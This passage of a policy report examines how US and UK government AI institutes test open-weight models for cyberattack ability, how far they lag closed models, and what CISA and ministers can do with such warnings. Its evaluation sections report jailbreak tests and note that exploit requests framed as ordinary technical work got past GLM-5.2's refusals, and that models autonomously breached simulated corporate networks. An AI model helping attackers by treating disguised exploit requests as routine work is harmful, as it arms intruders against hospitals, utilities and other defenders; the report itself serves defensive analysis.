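pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is the time since an American model had about the same ability.

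However, the eight-month lag is a poor guide to how long defenders have to prepare for better cyberattacks. The calculation gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking could therefore get the same overall lag as one with the opposite profile. The published cyber results come from one benchmark, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the puzzles.

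#### GLM-5.2

The GLM-5.2 assessment is more useful here because it measures cyber ability on a separate scale. There, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That lag is at the short end of UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. So the open-weight frontier was closer to the closed one in hacking than in general ability, at least on these benchmarks.

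For an attacker, the gap is probably smaller than the table shows. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, so an attacker has to choose between a stronger model that may block the work and a weaker one that allows it.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which present exploit writing as ordinary technical work. An attacker who hides a malicious purpose would therefore get help without changing the model's weights. People who run their own copy can also remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people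 can misuse the model.

These scores have several limits as evidence for a warning. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, so it tests how well the model exploits flaws but gives little evidence of whether it can find new ones. Both cyber benchmarks are public, so a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on tests it was less likely to have seen, and a private benchmark of its own would give CAISI a firmer basis for its cyber findings. CAISI's tests also have no human participants, so it has the same difficulty measuring uplift as the UK institute.

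#### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, adding a simulated corporate network to the exploit test. On ExploitBench, the model captured 32 per cent of the flags, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The best American models reached it on an average of 20.

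On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. With so few attempts, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Defenders can safely conclude that such attacks are possible with a downloadable model, but they cannot tell from this test how often the attacks would work.

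### Money and staff

CAISI does all this on a small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computing projects, has lent it another $10 million over two years, bringing this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The reporting office that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cost $8 million a year, most of CAISI's regular appropriation.

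Press comparisons with Britain differ because some count the loan and others don't. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, uses the $10 million figure and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer includes the loan and reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

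Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Keeping such people is difficult. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector and that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

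#### The bill in Congress

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress, 2026) would give CAISI a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June, and a week later the House Science Committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to none. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

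Obernolte himself considers $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew both because he could not yet say what the right numbers were. According to Transformer, House rules also keep a new bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI. Even the $20 million would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

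The bill had not become law by late August, and PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, listed no roll-call vote on it at that time. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Passing the bill would make CAISI harder to abolish without giving it power over developers. The bill would mainly let CAISI continue its present work, and it asks for a study of whether the office needs more authority or should move out of NIST. A companion bill from House Science Committee Republicans, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, may matter more for warnings. It would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, set up a voluntary programme and a national database for reports of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. A model that helps with an attack may be working as its developer intended, so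 whether a dangerous capability counts as a "flaw" would depend on the definitions NIST writes.

### The publication halt

CAISI's published reports are the only part of its work that a hospital or software maintainer can read without a government contact. The first sign of trouble with public disclosure came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI testing agreements from its website within a week, as CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports.

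On 9 June, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The story, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said White House officials had also ordered the May announcement removed, and that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies out of public view. Some saw the halt in publishing as part of a struggle over who controls model testing, since the order had given the security agencies work CAISI was already doing.

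On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that its reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

CAISI released its next report three weeks later, on 17 July. It covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, after the reported halt. CAISI had finished the assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026). Its assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The halt was therefore either temporary or incomplete, and the administration has not publicly said which.

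An exception for Chinese models seems the most likely explanation. Both July reports concern Chinese models and find them behind American ones, and in its 2025 AI Action Plan the administration had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. The executive order was also still being put into effect in July, since the testing framework was not due until 1 August. Even this exception may have lapsed by November, because the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

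Even the reports that did come out no longer included some findings. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He asked why officials had blocked its assessments and requested an answer by 1 September. The White House remains reluctant to release related material. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November Cairncross's office declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

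How much CAISI's silence affects defenders depends on the model. Many outside groups can test a well-known open-weight model, and UK AISI publishes its own results, so others can partly fill the gap. The silence would matter more if CAISI had learned something that others could not easily find out, perhaps from a TRAINS member or an American developer. CAISI could still tell other agencies, but a small utility would depend on one of them to pass the information on.

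### Directors and the White House

CAISI has had little stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him that month and resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), though Khanna's letter cites public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall too. Axios reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director. The department promised a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in November.

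The Associated Press also reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. ABC News does not identify the office. It may be the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. The force answers to him and his chief of staff, and its duties include dealing with critical infrastructure providers, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

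Critics of the arrangement fear that officials will change or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Nobody has to listen to CAISI, so it would gain a good deal from direct access to people who can instruct CISA, the NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services at once, and a warning about a pathogen might move faster that way than through NIST. But the same people could hold back a warning that embarrassed them or an American company, and the president has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

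The publication halt makes the pessimistic reading more plausible, since it showed White House officials using their influence over CAISI to limit what outsiders learned. A larger budget would support the optimistic reading, as would a case in which CAISI's finding led another agency to act. The Mythos and Fable affair in June could have been such a case, but CAISI played only a small part in it.

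### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department can use export controls to take a model off the market, but that power lies outside CAISI. In June 2026, the controls barred foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and from Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, probably because it could not quickly check every user's citizenship.

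CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer's account suggests that the tests had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the outcome reflected a contest among the president's advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access. CAISI also had a marginal role when the administration delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A warning that reaches an influential adviser may therefore have more effect than one backed by good test results.

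The same restriction would not work on downloaded weights, which no company controls. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the restriction. People outside the United States could run it without asking anyone. American export rules also generally exclude software that is already public. Even if the department changed those rules, people abroad could still copy the weights from each other.

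The department could still press Hugging Face to take down the main download page and press American cloud companies not to run the model, but a determined group could rent machines in another country.

Export controls could do much more in the weeks before publication if the developer is American. Posting weights on the open internet makes them available to foreigners, so the department could plausibly try to treat publication as an export and block it, though the developer might challenge this in court. The department has no comparable power over Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, although controls on advanced chips may slow their next models.

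## What the UK AI Security Institute can check and whom it can tell

UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI with several times the money, and it kept publishing its results in 2026 while the White House was restricting the publication of CAISI's. Neither body has power over developers. If the developer in the earlier example told UK AISI that the model it had published could guide novices through work on a pathogen, UK AISI could test the claim and brief ministers, but it could not order anyone to act.

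### Status and powers

AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry rather than an independent regulator. Ministers can probably change its tasks without asking Parliament. As Transformer notes, AISI has no direct regulatory powers.

The institute can download published weights, but it gets closed models before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later said that his government had worked with the White House to keep the institute's access. By November the institute was again testing an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before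 its release. A longer interruption would also have hurt the institute's work on open-weight models, because it measures them against closed ones.

In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. In that case a developer that discovered a dangerous capability in its own published model would still have no duty to tell anyone in Britain.

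### Money and staff

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputing worth more than £1.5 billion, so it should be able to run the largest open-weight models more easily than CAISI can.

Reports that the institute has six or eight times CAISI's funding differ mainly in whether they count CAISI's loan. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the institute's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million that Transformer counts with the loan and 8.9 times the $10 million that the Associated Press counts without it. The Associated Press's ratio of about eight probably reflects rounding or a different exchange rate.

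Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025. That is more than three and a half times its annual budget, so it almost certainly covers several years, and comparing it with a one-year American figure would greatly inflate the ratio. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute an extra £120 million in October. That sum may also cover several years. Spread over four, for example, it would add £30 million a year.

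These ratios are a poor measure of how much better the institute is at checking warnings, because CAISI can borrow experts and computers from other agencies and the institute also does other work. It studies how models persuade people, how to keep them under human control and how society can adapt to them, and it awards research grants.

### The July 2026 study of open-weight models

The institute's main published work on open-weight models is its July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered most likely to have the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight models when they were released. The study uses both short tasks that each test one skill and longer simulated attacks.

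The short tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would typically need.

| Level | Experience typically needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
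| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and scored it by its average success rate. It chose these 70 from a full set of 96 because they allowed comparisons with older models. As a check, it ran all 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The hardest level has only eight expert tasks, so reliably solving one more raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

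The longer test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network described earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a person steering the model, or an agentic offensive framework, could supply some of the planning, but missing skill would be harder to make up for.

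The open-weight models were also cheaper on the short tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although the institute ran the open models through other providers. An attacker using their own hardware would face different costs.

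The simulated attacks in the study face no active defenders. They also begin with the attacker already inside the network, so the study doesn't cover how an attacker gets in.

### How the institute calculates the lag

To calculate how far an open model is behind, the institute looks for the closed model that had about the same score earlier. If the open model came out on date *t*ₒ and the matching closed model on date *t*꜀, then

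lag = *t*ₒ − *t*꜀.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the lag was four months. The same method gives different lags for other tests and models.

| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
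| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older | More than 7 months |

The headline estimate of four to seven months combines two results for GLM-5.2, rather than giving a margin of error around one. The model looks four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a long attack. The whole difference comes from matching it to Opus 4.5 in one case and Opus 4.6 in the other, which were released three months apart. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what an intruder does, so a defender might reasonably give them more weight than AISI does.

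On its separate cyber scale, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. It used public benchmarks, while the British institute used its own tasks, so their agreement makes the four-month figure more believable, at least for short, self-contained work. The two institutes' results for DeepSeek V4-Pro are not comparable, because CAISI's eight-month lag covers five subjects and the British five-month lag covers only cyber.

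They also measure different gaps. CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones, as The Decoder describes, while the British study compares closed models with open ones. The measured lags are similar for now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If an American company published the weights of a leading model, only the lag in the British study would shrink.

### From lag to preparation time

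AISI treats the lag between closed and downloadable models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability. For example, a water company that learned in February 2026 what Opus 4.6 could do on short hacking tasks had until June to prepare, when GLM-5.2 offered much the same ability without the same safeguards.

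Defenders get less than the full lag between a closed release and an open-weight equivalent, because they first have to hear about the capability. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested the model on 10–13 November, OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, and the institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. If the lag is four to six months, an open-weight equivalent will arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027. A hospital that read the results on the day they came out would have three and a half to five and a half months to prepare. If it needed six months to buy and install a replacement for an old system, it would be too late even in the better case, unless it could take the system offline in the meantime.

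Preparation time also depends on attackers needing published weights. A foreign intelligence service may have its own capable model, and a criminal may get past the safeguards on a closed model.

The lag could change quickly. The institute measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In June 2026 one of its officials, Andrew Strait, put the lag at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). The July study found four to seven months, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was using four to six by December. The drop since 2025 is probably real, but the three estimates from 2026 overlap so much that they are poor evidence of a further decline.

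Large jumps in closed models add to the uncertainty. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found some of the biggest gains in cyber ability it had seen. It warns that its July result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat those gains. A lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model available to the public finished it in six or seven.

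The Decoder offers a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which here means training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the copied outputs would contain little about hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow down open models trained on their outputs. But the accusation is disputed, and GLM-5.2 is a counterexample to any general rule, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than in other subjects.

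The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out and grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in mid-June, and by mid-July, with no stronger weights available to download, the open frontier was five months behind. Defenders worried about an ability just beyond GLM-5.2's reach therefore had more time than the headline lag suggested. However, the institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, so the true gap may be a little smaller than it measured.

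A lag in months is also hard to translate into a difference in ability. The institute measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the leading model can (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and a model seven months behind about 36 per cent as long. Newer closed models have since improved faster than that trend, so the same lag may now represent a larger difference.

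### Ministers and developers

The institute's findings have a short path to the prime minister because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency that contains the NCSC. Henry de Zoete was chief executive by December 2026. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. Much of that influence seems to depend on the people in these jobs, so it could weaken when they leave.

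Ministers can pass a warning on to businesses, though they have no special technical channel for it. They have written an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats, recommending the same steps as for ordinary attacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. They advise boards to follow the government's code of practice on cyber governance, and companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a scheme for basic protections, and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings. A letter like this is more likely than a technical report to reach a company's directors, who can approve the money for security work.

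Developers of closed models get more specific information. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, which describe how the companies tested these models, both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. A developer can fix such problems before release or tighten its safeguards afterwards. A similar finding about GLM-5.2 could improve only Z.ai's next model.

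### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC can turn the institute's results into advice for network operators. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post by the two bodies on using AI to secure systems before an attack and spot threats sooner. The NCSC also advised on the institute's harder cyber ranges, and on 1 December 2026 the two bodies published companion pieces about the hardest range, Zero Energy.

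Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate route for the attacker to find, but this one has none. The NCSC helped review its security design. A model starts with a connection to the network and no login details, and has to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research part of the network. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. The institute spent five months building the range and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

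GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. A typical run with the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

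The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automatic security software but nobody monitoring it, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The institute intended the models to break into the external servers first, but a router error let them reach the protected internal servers directly. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies use. Like the institute's other cyber tests, this one did not measure uplift.

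Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, kept the advice within these limits in the agency's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Help Net Security's summary, he did not think the test proved that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a good security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Using the institute's lag of four to six months, he also expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

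That forecast gives defenders a rough deadline, and Haigh listed what organisations should do before it. They should treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. They should take systems off the internet where possible, record what remains exposed and who is responsible for it, and fix flaws in those systems within hours rather than days. They should replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor, and until then assume that attackers may already have broken in. Haigh also recommended stronger logins, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice at recovering from an attack.

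Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new and that only the urgency had changed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice is sound, but the organisations most at risk will find it hard to follow. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to patch within hours on a Saturday night. Disconnecting systems it doesn't need is probably the most useful item on the list for such a hospital, since a disconnected system needs no emergency patch.

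The NCSC can contact organisations individually through its Early Warning service, which told 8,500 of them about suspected break-ins in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The service relies on signs of an actual attack, which a capability warning does not contain. For now, capability warnings reach most British defenders through public posts and letters.

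New funding may make these warnings more specific. The government's October plan includes £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the centre records which British systems are exposed to the internet, as its name suggests, officials could use that record to identify systems a newly released model can attack and contact their owners directly.

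## What CISA can order, request and publish

In the United States, using test results to protect networks is mainly CISA's job, but it has no power to restrict an AI model or make a private utility install a security update.

Suppose CAISI confirms that a downloadable model can break into a common brand of firewall without human help, using a flaw that the firewall's maker has fixed. A federal department and a private water company both use the firewall, and neither has installed the fix. CISA could order the department to install it within days. It could identify the water company, explain the danger and offer to help, but the company would not have to act.

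### Orders to federal agencies

*Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, a section of the U.S. Code on the security of federal agencies' computer systems, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue orders. In practice, CISA issues them.

CISA usually gives orders through a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describes as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". A capability warning would probably justify one, since the definition doesn't require an attack. A well-tested finding that a downloadable model can break into systems like the government's gives CISA good reason to suspect a risk.

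CISA needs stronger grounds for an emergency directive, namely a known or suspected danger that poses a "substantial threat to the information security of an agency". It can then tell the head of the agency to take any lawful action in operating the agency's systems, including those a contractor runs for it. CISA must state the order's reasons and duration and use the least intrusive means available. The firewall finding would probably qualify, because the department runs the firewall. The Kimi K3 assessment probably would not have qualified by itself, because it concerned small, weakly defended business networks and named no product that agencies use. Without a named product, CISA would also have had trouble deciding what to order.

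Neither kind of order applies to national security systems or to certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from its policies, and the president can direct how the secretary uses either kind of order. The White House therefore has at least as much control over CISA's orders as it had over CAISI's publications.

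A CISA order could affect a model only on the government's own computers. CISA could presumably order agencies to stop running GLM-5.2, for example, but attackers would still have their copies.

Two less prominent parts of the same law may be more useful after a warning about open weights. The first lets CISA hunt for threats and vulnerabilities in civilian agencies' systems without their permission or even their knowledge. Nothing in the text seems to stop its staff from using a downloaded model for this, which would show which agency systems the model can attack. They would have to supervise the model closely because it could damage a live network. The second lets the head of any agency give CISA information for protecting computer systems, even where another law would normally forbid the disclosure. CAISI's parent department could use this provision to pass on a confidential test result,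 but the provision doesn't require it to do so.

### Tracing the owner of a vulnerable system

An internet scan can often reveal a vulnerable firewall but not its owner. CISA has a narrow power to identify the owner by subpoena. Under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, its director can issue a subpoena if CISA has found an internet-connected system with a specific security flaw, the flaw seems to relate to critical infrastructure, and CISA cannot identify the owner. The subpoena would typically go to the owner's internet provider and ask for basic details such as a name and address. CISA must notify the owner within seven days of receiving them. If the provider refuses to answer, the director can ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court.

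CISA's *Subpoena Process* explains that the procedure starts when CISA analysts detect a vulnerability in a connected system. A capability warning cannot start it because the warning doesn't identify a system. In the example, CISA would first have to find the water company's firewall online and confirm that it has the flaw.

Each CISA subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and none may cover home routers or other personal equipment. If CISA found 5,000 vulnerable firewalls with unknown owners, it would need at least 250 subpoenas and would have to coordinate them with the Justice Department. This process is manageable for a rare industrial controller but slow for a popular product that attackers are already probing with a new AI model.

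CISA can notify an owner of a flaw but can't order the owner to fix it. In September 2022 it began using an automated system that handles the subpoenas and lets analysts see whether an owner fixed the flaw after the notification, according to CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023). If the water company does nothing, CISA may well know, but it can only ask again.

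### Incident reports

A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires certain organisations to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA, but the requirement depends on a final rule. Under the U.S. Code, CISA's director must issue that rule and define in it which organisations are covered. It is uncertain whether the rule is in force in December 2026. Once it is, CISA will be able to request the information from an organisation that fails to report, and then issue a subpoena under a neighbouring section of the Code.

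The status of the rule makes little difference to capability warnings, because the duty to report begins with an incident, as it does under the California and New York laws. Still, if several utilities later reported similar automated intrusions, CISA could tell others that attackers had begun using a capability that testers had already described.

### Scanning, technical help and alerts

CISA also offers free services, including its Cyber Hygiene programme, which scans internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. Federal agencies must give CISA access for these scans, as CISA (2026) reminded them in June, but private organisations can choose whether to take part. A scan could find the water company's unpatched firewall before an attacker does, but it is less likely to find a flaw that nobody has catalogued, which is where a model that discovers new flaws would be most dangerous.

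The law also lets CISA send technical staff to help a company, but only if the company asks. The director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over who receives this help. CISA may also write instructions for protecting products that their makers no longer support, which could matter a good deal to utilities with old equipment.

Public alerts need the least justification. The law lists sharing "analysis, and warnings" with people outside the federal government among CISA's functions, so CISA could publish advice based on a capability warning alone. The law also directs CISA to tailor information to particular sectors where appropriate, so a bulletin for water companies could explain which of their usual systems a new model can attack. In practice, CISA has often waited for attacks before publishing alerts. Its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive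 Frameworks*, followed numerous incidents to which the agency had already responded.

| Power | Whom it binds | Trigger | Is a capability warning enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directive | Federal civilian agencies | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk | Probably |
| Emergency directive | Federal civilian agencies | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | Probably, if it concerns systems that agencies run |
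| Subpoena to trace an owner | Whoever holds the owner's details | A specific flaw in a critical-infrastructure system with an unknown owner | No |
| Incident reporting, once the rule is in force | Critical-infrastructure organisations that the rule covers | An incident or ransom payment | No |
| Cyber Hygiene scanning | Federal civilian agencies; voluntary for others | A standing duty for agencies; a request from others | Not needed |
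| Public alert | Nobody | CISA's own judgement | Yes |

### Directive 26-04

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, on 10 June 2026, eight days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that officials had described it in advance as one of the order's first results. The directive is the clearest case so far of CISA using its power over agencies in response to what AI can do. In explaining the directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites the possibility that attackers' use of AI will shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

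#### How it sets a deadline

The directive replaced two older ones, from 2019 and 2021. The 2021 directive created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. It gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw on the list and six months to fix an older one, whether the affected system was an internal server or a public website.

Under the new directive, agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

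- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

Each question has two possible answers, so there are 16 combinations. When Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, announced the directive, he explained that a flaw meeting at least three of the criteria gets a three-day deadline. Five combinations qualify, and SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* describes the same combinations one by one. One of them is a flaw that is not known to have been exploited but is exposed, automatable and gives total control.

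The other deadlines are 14 days, 60 days and the next major upgrade. The examples below come from Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities.

| Type of flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Meets at least three of the four criteria | 3 days |
| In the catalogue, but on an internal system, not automatable, and gives only partial control | 14 days |
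| Automatable, but on an internal system, not in the catalogue, and gives only partial control | 60 days |
| Meets none of the criteria | Next scheduled major upgrade |

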